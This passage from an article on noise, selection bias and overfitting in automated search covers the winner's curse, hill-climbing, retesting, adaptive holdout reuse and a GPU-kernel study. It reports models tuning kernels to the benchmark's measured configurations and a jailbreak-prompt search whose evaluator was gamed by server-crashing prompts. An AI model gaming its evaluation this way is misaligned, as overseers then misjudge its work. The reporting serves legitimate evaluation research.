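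According to the formula, a gain of 0.045 from ten seeds requires a standard deviation of about 0.029, nearly three times that of the random forests, so the first experiment must have had a more variable model or an additional source of randomness. Roth does not say which model produced the 0.045 or explain the difference. For random forests, 0.016 is the better figure, and Roth also uses it to discuss what a researcher gains by trying ten seeds.

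Even 0.016 is probably too high for a typical data set. In a separate check, the standard deviation between random-forest seeds was below 0.0027 on half of the data sets. At that level, picking the best of ten seeds gains only about 0.004, so a minority of data sets with very unstable results probably accounts for much of the average.

Roth concludes that the gain from picking the best seed vanishes once a data set has 5,000 rows. In the supporting experiment, the gain from ten seeds was 0.059 at 2,000 rows and 0.007 at 5,000, but the first figure comes from 239 data sets and the second from a different group of 152 larger ones. If noise falls with the square root of the number of rows, going from 2,000 to 5,000 should reduce the gain only to about 0.037. Much of the drop may therefore come from the change of data sets. Larger tests do reduce the gain, but 5,000 rows is not a reliable cut-off.

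### Equally good systems, unequal searches

The team that tries more variants can appear to have the better system even if it doesn't. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which every variant of every system would get 59.6% of questions right in the long run. System A had between 3 and 50 variants and system B always had 3, all tested on the same 500 questions. Each system's score was that of its best variant. Zhang and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times for each number of variants.

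| Variants tried by A | Inflation of A's score, in points | Inflation predicted by c(n) | How often A appeared better | Share of all variants that were A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The set-up implies that, on a given set of 500 questions, chance gives each variant's score a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The third column multiplies this by c(n), and its predictions are within 0.3 points of every result. Zhang and colleagues instead compare their results with the approximation √(2 ln n), which is too high.

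All the variants are equally good, so each has the same chance of getting the top score. If 50 of the 53 belong to A, A should get a false win about 94% of the time.

Giving the two systems different questions helped only a little. The system that tried more variants still won between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the numbers used. One set of questions may happen to be easier, which raises the scores of all the variants tested on it and sometimes outweighs the advantage of trying more variants. Scoring the chosen variants on questions not used to choose them, as Zhang and colleagues do in their reporting method SIREN, kept the average error within 0.4 points.

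Their tests with real models are harder to interpret. They tuned prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions, and the best variant's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. But the reference value is based on a nearly random choice from the shortlist, in which a variant that scores 10 points higher is only about 11% more likely to be picked. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the best variant really is better than a random one.

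### Rankings that depend on the number of runs

Comparisons between search programs have a similar problem, because the program that is better on average may not produce the best single result. Oved and colleagues ranked EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve by their average result from one run and by their best result from forty. The leader changed on two of the five problems. One was Cloudcast, where the task is to plan how to send data to many destinations cheaply. The other was the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

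| Problem | Search program | Average of one run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (score × 1,000) | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (score × 100) | EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| | AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last by average score but first by best score. Like scheduler B, it has a lower average and more variation, but its high score is repeatable. The Cloudcast evaluator is deterministic, so EvoX's best program would score 1.82 again on the same test cases. EvoX is a reasonable choice for someone who can do forty runs and needs one good program, but AdaEvolve is the better choice for someone who can do only one run.

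On a third problem, assigning language models to servers, AdaEvolve's average score was only 0.03 above EvoX's, but its best run was 0.53 above EvoX's best. EvoX's best run was 0.002 above its own average, so extra runs barely raised its score. On the transaction problem, the extra runs also exposed the partial-schedule exploit, which distorts that ranking.

Each forty-run figure is the highest score from a single set of forty runs, so another set could produce a different leader, especially on the Heilbronn problem, where EvoX's lead over AdaEvolve is less than 1%. Oved and colleagues also estimated how often smaller budgets give a different ranking from the full forty runs. These estimates show how quickly the ranking settles within their data, but not whether the final ranking is correct.

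Estimates for fewer runs are more stable, because they can use every possible subset of the forty. If n runs have scores x₁ to xₙ in increasing order, the expected best of k runs is

Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The run in position i is the best of a subset only if the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 below it.

For example, suppose five runs score 70, 72, 73, 75 and 80. The expected best of one run is the mean, 74. For two runs, the 80 is the higher score in four of the ten possible pairs, the 75 in three, the 73 in two and the 72 in one, so the expected best is 76.3. For five runs the formula gives 80, but that figure depends entirely on one run. Oved and colleagues therefore also plotted their results without each program's best run (or its best two on the transaction problem) to show the general trend.

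### When the best run is the right result

A mathematician looking for a record-breaking construction needs only one, so they can reasonably make a thousand runs and keep the best. In the Heilbronn problem, anyone can calculate the area of the smallest triangle from the coordinates of the points. If the calculation is exact, the score contains no noise and doesn't depend on how the other runs did, so shrinking it towards their average would be a mistake.

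The best of several seeds can also be the right score for a program that its users will run several times. Suppose a delivery company has time to run a randomised route planner ten times each night and can measure the length of each route exactly. It will use the shortest route, so the planner's value to the company is its expected best result in ten runs, and a planner with a worse average but more variation may be the better choice. This reasoning applies because the company controls the planner's random choices. It doesn't apply when the seeds determine something the user can't control, such as the lengths of the jobs that arrive at a data centre.

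When the score is noisy, a team can still choose the best of many runs if it then retests the winner on new seeds. In the shrinkage example, the winner of ten looked 1.72 above average, but a retest would on average put it only 0.34 above. The noise on a single new seed has a standard deviation of 1, so the retest should average many seeds. The team must also accept the result, because if it retests several finalists and reports the highest new score, it has selected on noise again.

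The best run still doesn't measure how well the search method usually performs. Suppose one method finds a record construction in 5% of its runs and another finds it in 50%. With forty runs each, the first has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once and the second is almost certain to, so a table of best results would usually show a tie. But the first method needs an average of twenty runs to find the construction, while the second needs two.

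## Hill-climbing on a noisy score

A hill-climber picks a winner at every step, and the next candidate must beat that winner's score. Luck can therefore influence every step, whereas a search that scores all its candidates before picking the highest makes only one such selection. *Rehearse* (2026) describes hill-climbing as the basic loop for AI agents that do machine-learning research, with a full training job to test each change. If the loop never retests the current winner, a score that was high by luck stands until another candidate beats it.

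### The ratchet

Suppose every edit to a scheduler is useless. All versions keep 72% of capacity in use on average, and their scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The search scores each version on one new seed and keeps the version if its score beats the recorded one.

The second candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first. The third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of "improvements" over the first candidate is therefore

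1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final recorded score is the highest of 100 draws. By the formula for the expected maximum, it averages 2.5 standard deviations above the true score.

| Candidates tried | "Improvements" over the first | Average recorded score | Chance that a 75% scheduler beats that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 76.6 | 29% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 79.5 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 81.7 | 1% |

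The log of this search looks like real progress because gains come quickly at first and then become rarer, as they do when a search runs out of easy improvements.

The last column shows how the incumbent's recorded score can keep a better scheduler from replacing it. A scheduler with a true average of 75% is one standard deviation better than the rest. After 100 candidates, it must score above 79.5% to replace the incumbent, which happens on only about 7% of seeds. If the search tested it and the incumbent once each on new seeds, the better scheduler would score higher 76% of the time.

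Early in a search, when the score to beat is still low, noise mostly leads to accepting harmful edits. An edit that lowers the true score by 3 points will still beat an accurately scored incumbent on 16% of seeds. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that the average error on those seeds is 1.53 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the 3-point loss looks like a gain of about 1.6 points.

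Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that harmful edits are common. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored rewrites on 600 separate questions to estimate each rewrite's true effect. After the first rewrite, which often helped, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the model and task.

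The luck in these experiments came mainly from the small question set, so it was test-case error rather than noise. An inflated record misleads the loop either way. Hu and Tang call the blocking effect "lock-in". With 16 questions, changes that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points expected from a fresh set of questions. This fits lock-in, because an inflated score for the earlier winner makes later gains look smaller, but the experiment could not isolate the cause.

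### Google's search for probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind had this problem with AlphaEvolve. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It needs far less computing than checking every request with a second language model. Training starts from random weights, so the same probe design has different error rates for each seed.

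AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and generated and scored about 2,500 others in a single run. The evaluator trained each design, measured several kinds of error on separate validation data, multiplied each error rate by a weight and returned the largest weighted error rate. The weight was 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 4 for missed attacks.

The score improved sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues think this gain came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do better on that particular trade-off between errors. A design trained on a favourable seed could therefore become a parent without being a better design.

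The search still found a better probe. By the run's own measure, it cut the starting design's test error by about half. In the final comparison, which weighted the errors differently and used a wider range of tests, the error fell by 28%, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the test results improved less than they had expected from the search curve.

The evolved design improved most on attacks hidden in very long prompts, missing 5% of them where the starting design missed 88%. It may have had an advantage over the other probes in the comparison, because AlphaEvolve's evaluator had used some long prompts and the other probes were exposed to them only in the final tests. However, it also did well on another model with different data. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and resampled the results, and the evolved design beat the starting one more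 than 96% of the time. A probe the researchers designed themselves did about as well as AlphaEvolve's.

To reduce the noise, the team made the evaluator train each design with several seeds. They also simulated a simplified search, with one distribution for true improvements and another for measurement noise, to see whether more seeds would justify the extra computing. They recommend starting with a small run, tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise, and working out why those measures lag before a longer run.

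In a separate search for prompts that get past Gemini's safeguards, the evaluator counted an unanswered request as a success. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, which left the requests unanswered. The team fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure. Extra seeds would not have helped, because the error was in the evaluator.

### Experiments built on lucky results

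AI agents make the same mistake when they judge their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of agents doing open-ended research. One task was the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to break the record for training a small language model quickly. Shi and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's verdict on its results, then checked the logs to see whether the result had beaten the best so far in that run.

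Only 16% of the speedrun results that agents called improvements were real improvements, compared with 1% of those they called no improvement. The verdicts were therefore somewhat informative, but a single comparison was weak evidence, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most edits did.

In later experiments, the agents modified or extended 91% of the results they had claimed as improvements, compared with 20% of those they had judged no better. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a gain that was not real.

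Noise may not explain every false claim of improvement, since an agent could have compared its change with an older version instead of the best one. Some of the "real" gains may also have been luck, because a gain counted as real if a single logged result beat the previous best. On a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of claimed improvements were real, about the same as the 31% rate of real improvement among experiments on which the agent gave no verdict.

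*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search that evolved teams of small language models to write code. Each generation used 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised a score by 4 percentage points. Scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs of each main configuration, and the best team on the retest did not come from the search with the highest score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate or removing the randomness from the models' output.

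### Scores that fell and scores that rose

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports less clear results from a search for *intrinsic rewards*, which are extra rewards that help a learning agent explore, such as a reward for picking up an object. Each candidate was a set of twelve numbers that defined such a reward. Two searches each tried 120 candidates. One drew them at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates in batches and shifts towards the regions that scored well.

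A candidate's score measured how well agents learned two small grid-world tasks, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each search on ten new seeds per task:

| Search method | Score during the search | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
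| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random finalist. The new seeds reversed that order.

The winner's curse would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the others rose, since those finalists were also the top three of 120. Metoyer suggests that the change of seeds could account for the changes in score and that different processors added noise, but does not test either explanation. Each batch had its own seeds, so candidates from a batch with easy seeds had an advantage over those from other batches. Two of the three CMA-ES finalists, numbers 92 and 94, probably came from the same batch of ten.

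An inflated score also didn't mean a worse reward. Metoyer compared the reward chosen from the CMA-ES search with the one chosen from random search on 20 further seeds. The two showed no clear difference on the original two tasks, and the CMA-ES reward did better on a third task that neither search had used. Comparing only one reward from each search can't show which method is better. The retest used 120 of the 1,560 training runs, less than 8%, and changed which CMA-ES candidate Metoyer selected.

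### Lucky code and lucky ideas

A high score can also come from implementation details that still help on new data. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, separated the quality of an idea from the quality of one program that implements it. They wrote short descriptions of ways to improve a classifier, such as filtering out some of its input features, and had AI agents write several independent programs for each description. They assigned 3,048 programs in total, across 31 classification tasks.

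On 18 of the tasks, they chose the idea whose five programs had the best average score on development data and kept its highest-scoring program. They then tested that program on separate data against twelve new programs for the same idea. It beat the new programs by an average of 0.38 percentage points when the agents worked under tight limits, and by 0.45 when the agents had more freedom.

For a program search, this lasting advantage is part of the program's true value, because the user will run that exact code. It misleads only someone who takes the score as evidence for the idea and plans to write the program again. The development scores did overstate the chosen programs' gains, which shrank by 0.24 and 0.68 points on the separate data. The change of data and a larger training set may both have contributed to the drop.

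Some results are evidence against routine repetition. Depending on the group of tasks and how much freedom the agents had, 69–83% of the programs scored exactly the same on all three seeds, so retesting them on more seeds would have been useless. Judging each idea by the average of five programs instead of one also gave no clear advantage (adjusted p ≥ 0.56 in all the main tests).

Eighteen tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The selected programs' advantage came mostly from a handful of tasks and was only 0.02–0.03 points on a typical one. But the contrast with the speedrun, where results varied more between reruns than they did with most edits, shows that a team should measure the noise before spending resources to reduce it.

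### Retesting the incumbent

The direct remedy for an inflated record is to retest the incumbent. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes *single evaluation*, which keeps a candidate's first score, from *re-evaluation*, which rescores the incumbent at every comparison. With one new candidate per turn, re-evaluation doubles the number of tests.

A search can use fewer tests by retesting a candidate only when it beats the current best, then recording the retest score instead of the winning one. The retest can also be lucky, and a lucky score stays on record longest because it is hard to beat. Averaging repeated retests gradually corrects the error.

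An accurate record of the incumbent's score also makes it easier for useless edits to beat it. If every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, about half will beat the incumbent's true score on a single seed. If each apparent win triggers ten more tests, 100 candidates will take about 600 tests instead of 100.

Theory also gives a reason not to retest. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses a hill-climber that tries to turn a random string of n bits into all ones. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. At each step, the hill-climber changes one random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. With probability q, the evaluator instead scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

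Without retesting, the expected number of turns is at most about

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)²

When noise affects half of all tests, this limit is only six times as high as it is without noise. With retesting on every turn, the search time grows faster than any power of n unless the noise rate is at most on the order of (log n)/n².

A string of 100 bits whose first 50 are correct shows why. If q is 10%, noise hits one of the correct bits in 5% of retests and usually makes the incumbent look much worse, so a damaged string can replace it. A change that corrects the first wrong bit comes up on only 1% of turns, so the search loses progress faster than it makes it. If the search never retests the incumbent, the high recorded score protects it from being replaced by a damaged string.

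Noise rarely inflates a score in this problem, because it would have to flip the right bit. When a score is inflated, the search can recover by finding a string whose true value matches it. Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other standard problems if candidates' true values vary more than the noise. That condition fails in the scheduler example, where no edit changes the true value, and it probably fails late in many real searches, when most edits have little effect.

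Arnold and Beyer found a similar benefit earlier, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, which studied a simple evolutionary search on a smooth mathematical function. Failing to retest the parent made it look better than it was, which reduced the share of successful candidates but improved the search's performance. Markon, Arnold and colleagues (2001) suggest in *Thresholding* that the parent's inflated score keeps out worse candidates whose scores are inflated by noise.

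Antipov and Doerr note that evolutionary algorithms also tend to tolerate noise better when they have more than one parent. AlphaEvolve keeps many programs in its database, so one lucky score can't block all progress. However, a program with a lucky score still becomes a parent more often than it should.

### Comparing candidates on the same seeds

Two schedulers that face the same random job lengths tend to have good and bad luck together, so much of the noise cancels in a comparison. If each score has standard deviation σ and the two scores have correlation ρ on shared seeds, the average difference over n seeds has a standard deviation of

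σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With σ at 3 points, a team needs 72 separate seeds per scheduler for a true difference of 1 point to equal two standard deviations of the measured difference. If both schedulers run on the same seeds and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the team needs only 15. For a true difference of half a point, both numbers quadruple.

The benefit of sharing seeds depends on the program. If an edit changes the order in which the code uses random numbers, the same seed can affect the old and new versions' scores in unrelated ways. The correlation between the scores is then close to zero, and sharing seeds saves nothing.

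A search that keeps the same seeds can reuse the incumbent's stored scores, but it will gradually favour candidates that suit those seeds. Drawing new seeds each round gives fresh evidence, but the search must then rerun the incumbent on each new set. Metoyer's searches tested candidates in the same batch on the same seeds but chose finalists from different batches, so the scores that decided the final ranking were not all paired.

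### Requiring a margin

Another approach is to keep a candidate only if it beats the current solution by more than a set threshold. Markon and colleagues studied this rule in 2001 on a simplified elevator-control problem, and *Threshold Selection, Hypothesis Tests, and DOE Methods* (Beielstein and Markon, 2002) related it to statistical hypothesis testing.

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, uses the term "champion pollution" for a lucky candidate becoming the incumbent. Its rule accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately. For a smaller gain, the system runs the candidate on a second seed and accepts it only if both results beat the incumbent. These are the chances of acceptance with normally distributed noise:

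| Candidate | Incumbent's recorded score | Keep if better | *AutoScientists* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Accurate | 50% | 26% |
| Better by one standard deviation | Accurate | 84% | 73% |
| Better by one standard deviation | Too high by 2.5 standard deviations | 7% | 0.5% |

The rule roughly halves the false gains and loses few real ones when the record is accurate, but it blocks almost everything when the record is inflated, so it works best alongside retests of the incumbent. The system estimates the noise from pairs of runs of the same code, which it collects as it goes, so it doesn't need separate experiments. If the n pairs differ by d₁ to dₙ, the estimated standard deviation is √(Σdᵢ²/(2n)).

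*ScienceClaw* (2026) counts how many test cases improve instead of measuring the size of the gain. Suppose a useless edit affects two cases, and each has a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse. A rule that requires more improvements than losses accepts the edit 17% of the time, while a rule that requires both cases to improve accepts it 1% of the time. But the stricter rule also rejects more good edits, and the search stalls if no candidate can pass. For an edit that gives each case a 50% chance of improving and a 10% chance of getting worse, acceptance falls from 65% to 25%.

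The right margin depends on the quality of the proposals as well as the noise. For a single candidate with normally distributed effects and independent noise, Hu and Tang give the best threshold as

−μ × e²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of an edit, s is the standard deviation of those effects and e is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. If the average edit costs 2 points, s is 2 and e is 3, a candidate should win by at least 4.5 points. If the average edit has no effect, the best margin is zero, however large the noise.

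This formula considers one decision at a time. In complete runs with 16 questions, Hu and Tang found that a rule calibrated this way finished 2.1 points below plain keep-if-better on average (standard error 1.1). Choosing a candidate on half the questions and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Neither rule helped, though the differences are not statistically clear. A standard significance test did much worse, losing 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another on a question-classification task.

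The incumbent's inflated score may already have acted as a margin, so a second margin added little protection. Strict rules may also have rejected the large early gains available from a one-sentence starting instruction. The experiments covered only prompts, so margins could still help in program searches where most edits are harmful and testing is very noisy.

### Spending more seeds on close contests

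Much like successive halving, a search can run fewer tests by starting each candidate on a few seeds and adding more only for those that score close to the incumbent.

Ning and colleagues tried a version of this by replaying their saved results. They started with one program for each of four ideas, then added four more for each of the top two, which took twelve programs instead of the twenty needed to test every idea five times. When the agents had more freedom, the chosen idea fell short of the best one by an average of 0.41 points with one program per idea, 0.32 with the twelve-program rule and 0.27 with all twenty. When the agents had tight limits, the average shortfall was about 0.49 points with either one program per idea or all twenty.

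They also tested a rule that added programs only when the top two ideas were close. It added them in 85–90% of cases, so it used about eleven programs on average. Most of the saving came from ignoring the bottom two ideas, since there was rarely a clear leader.

More seeds for the same program are not always the best use of extra tests. Suppose a team writes J programs for an idea and tests each on K seeds. The variance of their average is

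σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

where σ_M measures how much programs for the same idea differ and σ_R measures how much one program varies between seeds. Extra seeds reduce only the second term. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, writing and checking a program took about three or four times as long as testing it on a seed. By their estimate, a second seed would have been worthwhile only if that ratio had been above roughly 10 to 13. A search that wants to choose between two finished programs can't make this trade, because extra programs tell it nothing about those two.

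A search that adds seeds until one scheduler is clearly better also needs a maximum number of seeds, because no number will separate two schedulers that are equally good. If it reaches the maximum, it can keep the current scheduler, since the two are probably so close that the choice makes little difference.

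## Searching against the same test cases again and again

A hill-climber can make false progress even when its evaluator has no flaws and always gives the same candidate the same score. Each score gives the proposer information about the particular test cases, and the search keeps candidates that happen to suit those cases. This produces test-case error, G, which can grow for as long as the search reuses the cases.

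Suppose a scheduler has 100 tie-breaking rules, such as whether to prefer the older or the newer of two equally suitable machines. Each rule has two options that are equally good over all workloads, but on the three test workloads one option happens to add 0.1 points to the score and the other subtracts 0.1. If someone sets every rule at random, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the best of 100 random settings will score about 2.5 points too high. With 100 evaluations, a hill-climber can reach a score 10 points too high by switching one rule at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. The scheduler's true performance stays the same.

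Unlike random search, hill-climbing is *adaptive*: later candidates depend on earlier scores. In this example, the best of k random settings gains at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations, while k adaptive tests gain √k.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on data with no real patterns. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every case as if by coin toss. Half the cases formed a training set and the other half a *holdout*, a test set kept apart from training. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and used the holdout only to confirm them. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of the 500 strongest confirmed attributes. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such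 data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout.

### How much a search can learn from its scores

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) adapts a standard argument to put an upper limit on how far a score can exceed the true value. It assumes that the N test cases are a random sample of the cases users care about, and that a candidate's result on any one case lies within a range of width B (100 points for a score from 0 to 100). The search receives k bits of feedback in total, where one bit is one yes-or-no answer.

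1. Treat the proposer's random choices as settled before the search begins, since they don't depend on the test cases. The first candidate is then fixed. If the evaluator answers only "better" or "not better", there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on. Together they form a tree, which someone could in principle write down before drawing any test cases.
2. With k bits of feedback, the tree contains at most 2ᵏ candidates. Adding the starting program keeps the total below 2ᵏ⁺¹, or equal to it at most.
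3. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any candidate fixed before the draw. The chance that its average over N cases exceeds its true value by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
4. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule called the union bound. The chance that any candidate in the tree scores more than r too high is therefore at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ × exp(−2Nr²/B²).
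5. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for r gives

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Every candidate that the search produces is in the tree, so with probability at least 1 − β, none of them scores more than r too high, whatever strategy the proposer follows, even if it tries to game the score. Gallego also wrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

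Gallego works through a search with ten rounds, three test cases and a 5% risk. The first row below adds a candidate chosen without any feedback, for comparison.

| Feedback | Bits | r with 3 cases | Cases needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one candidate fixed in advance | 0 | 0.71B | 150 |
| One bit per round | 10 | 1.33B | 530 |
| Three full-precision speeds per round | 1,920 | 14.9B | 67,000 |

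No score can be wrong by more than B, so a limit of 1.33B guarantees nothing. The scores may not be badly wrong, but three cases are too few to rule that out.

The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of feedback the search receives. A search with 1,000 one-bit rounds would need about 35,000 cases to guarantee every score to within 0.1B. Guaranteeing only the final winner's score takes about 150 new cases, which is the reason to run a final held-out test.

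### Programs that recognise their test cases

The bound matters more because some searches can come close to it. Gallego proves this by showing that one-bit comparisons are enough to inflate a score in proportion to √(k/N), the same rate as in the bound. The key assumption is that programs can recognise test cases, or at least types of test case, and behave differently on each.

Suppose the evaluator has 48 workloads drawn at random from a year, with all twelve months equally likely. One candidate scores 10 points higher than the current scheduler on January workloads and 10 points lower on February ones. It is no better overall, but it gets a higher score if the sample contains more January workloads than February ones. One comparison shows which of the two months is more common in the sample. After six comparisons, the search can build a scheduler that favours the more common month in each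 of six pairs. This scheduler performs the same as the current one over the whole year, but its score is about 2.8 points higher on average.

The effect grows with the size of the shift. In Gallego's simulation, which used the same number of cases and types, the inflation was 14 points on a 100-point scale with the largest shift the theorem allows, while the theorem guarantees only about 3.

A program has more trouble recognising test cases when they come from a huge range of values. If a test can use any of 100,000 problem sizes, a program can name only a few of them in its code, and Gallego proves that naming them gains it very little. But it can still group sizes into ranges and treat each range differently. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, grouping produced more than forty times as much inflation as naming single values.

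### An experiment with GPU kernels

Gallego then examined how often ordinary searches produce programs that suit only their test cases. Ten of the tasks came from *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), an earlier benchmark of scientific computing problems for Apple's graphics processors, such as simulating waves or gravity. The later study added twelve cryptography tasks, called Metal-ZK.

Each task has a correct starting kernel, three measured configurations and one hidden configuration. A configuration is a setting, such as the problem size, that the kernel reads when it runs. The instructions for the cryptography tasks require kernels that work for any configuration.

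Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model received the best kernel so far and the previous attempt, with its speed and correctness on every measured configuration. It then wrote a new kernel, which was kept if it scored better. The score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, or zero if any output was wrong. Gallego tested the hidden configuration only after the search and never showed the model the result. The models were not prompted to game the score, but some wrote that they were targeting the benchmark's sizes, much like the models that deliberately targeted their scorers.

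The models completed 65 searches, and 53 of them made the kernel at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. Of these wins, 37 (70%) were also correct and at least 5% faster on the hidden configuration. The other 16 (30%) failed to transfer. They were nine of the 32 cryptography wins and seven of the 21 scientific ones. Treating the wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate.

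Many of the gains that transferred were large. On one elliptic-curve task, Opus 4.7's kernel was 2.70 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. The kernel read the curve's constants at run time and didn't rely on any particular values.

Gallego sorted the failures by cause and identified a further group of wins that passed the hidden test for the wrong reason:

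| Cause | Wins | Example | Speed-up, measured | Speed-up, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured configurations | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Faulty code for unmeasured configurations | 2 | Random sampling, Opus 4.7 | 10.6× | Wrong output |
| Reliance on the pattern of the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement (benign) | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26× | 1.00× |
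| Hidden configuration disclosed (passed) | 4 | Keccak hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

*Tuning for the measured configurations.* Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that combines d tables of numbers. All three measured configurations have d = 2, while the hidden one has d = 3 and uses a different kind of arithmetic. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for everything else. This did not break the rule against fixing such values at compile time, because the kernel read d at run time and then branched on it.

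A kernel can favour the measured configurations even without such a branch. On a multiplication task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a small lookup table. The measured configurations call the routine three times per thread, and on these the new kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The hidden configuration calls it fifteen times per thread, which overfilled the processor's fast storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times that of the starting kernel.

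Whether this kind of tuning is an error depends on what users need. GPT-5.5 wrote fast Fourier transforms for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, which ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel. At the hidden test size of 256, the new kernel fell back on a method that needs about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the starting kernel, and it ran at 0.23 times the starting kernel's speed. A laboratory that uses only the three measured sizes would still get its results almost three times as fast.

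Opus 4.7 wrote faulty code for unmeasured configurations of the sampling task, which draws random points in d dimensions. It wrote separate versions of the code for d = 8, 16 and 32, and used the version for 32 for every other value. At the hidden d = 24, that version processed 32 entries where only 24 existed, and the spread of its samples was far from correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both kept a general version for other values, and GPT-5.5 also added one for d = 24. Both models' code ran more than 17 times as fast as the starting kernel on the hidden configuration.

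The bucket task adds points into numbered buckets, and Gemini's kernel relied on the points being spread evenly, as they are in the measured data. In the hidden data, about 38% of them go into one bucket. The kernel assigned each bucket to a single worker, so the worker with the busiest bucket held up the rest.

At the hidden size of the wave simulation, the starting kernel and the winner both reached 97% of the hardware's limit. Opus 4.7's improvement was real, but it didn't show at this size because the starting kernel was already so close to the limit.

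Three of the cryptography tasks accidentally named their hidden configuration in the instructions. Gemini's hashing kernel had a special path for that configuration, so the hidden test no longer measured how general the kernel was. Gallego counts four such wins as successful transfers. Without them, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

Most of the failures were also mild. Twelve of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting kernel or gave wrong output on the hidden configuration, but eight of these were only 3–12% slower. Timing noise could explain some of the small losses. On a heat-flow task in Metal-Sci, two searches never improved on the starting kernel and returned it unchanged, yet in Gallego's final comparison these identical copies measured 14% and 18% slower than the original.

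### Removing the disclosure, and other checks

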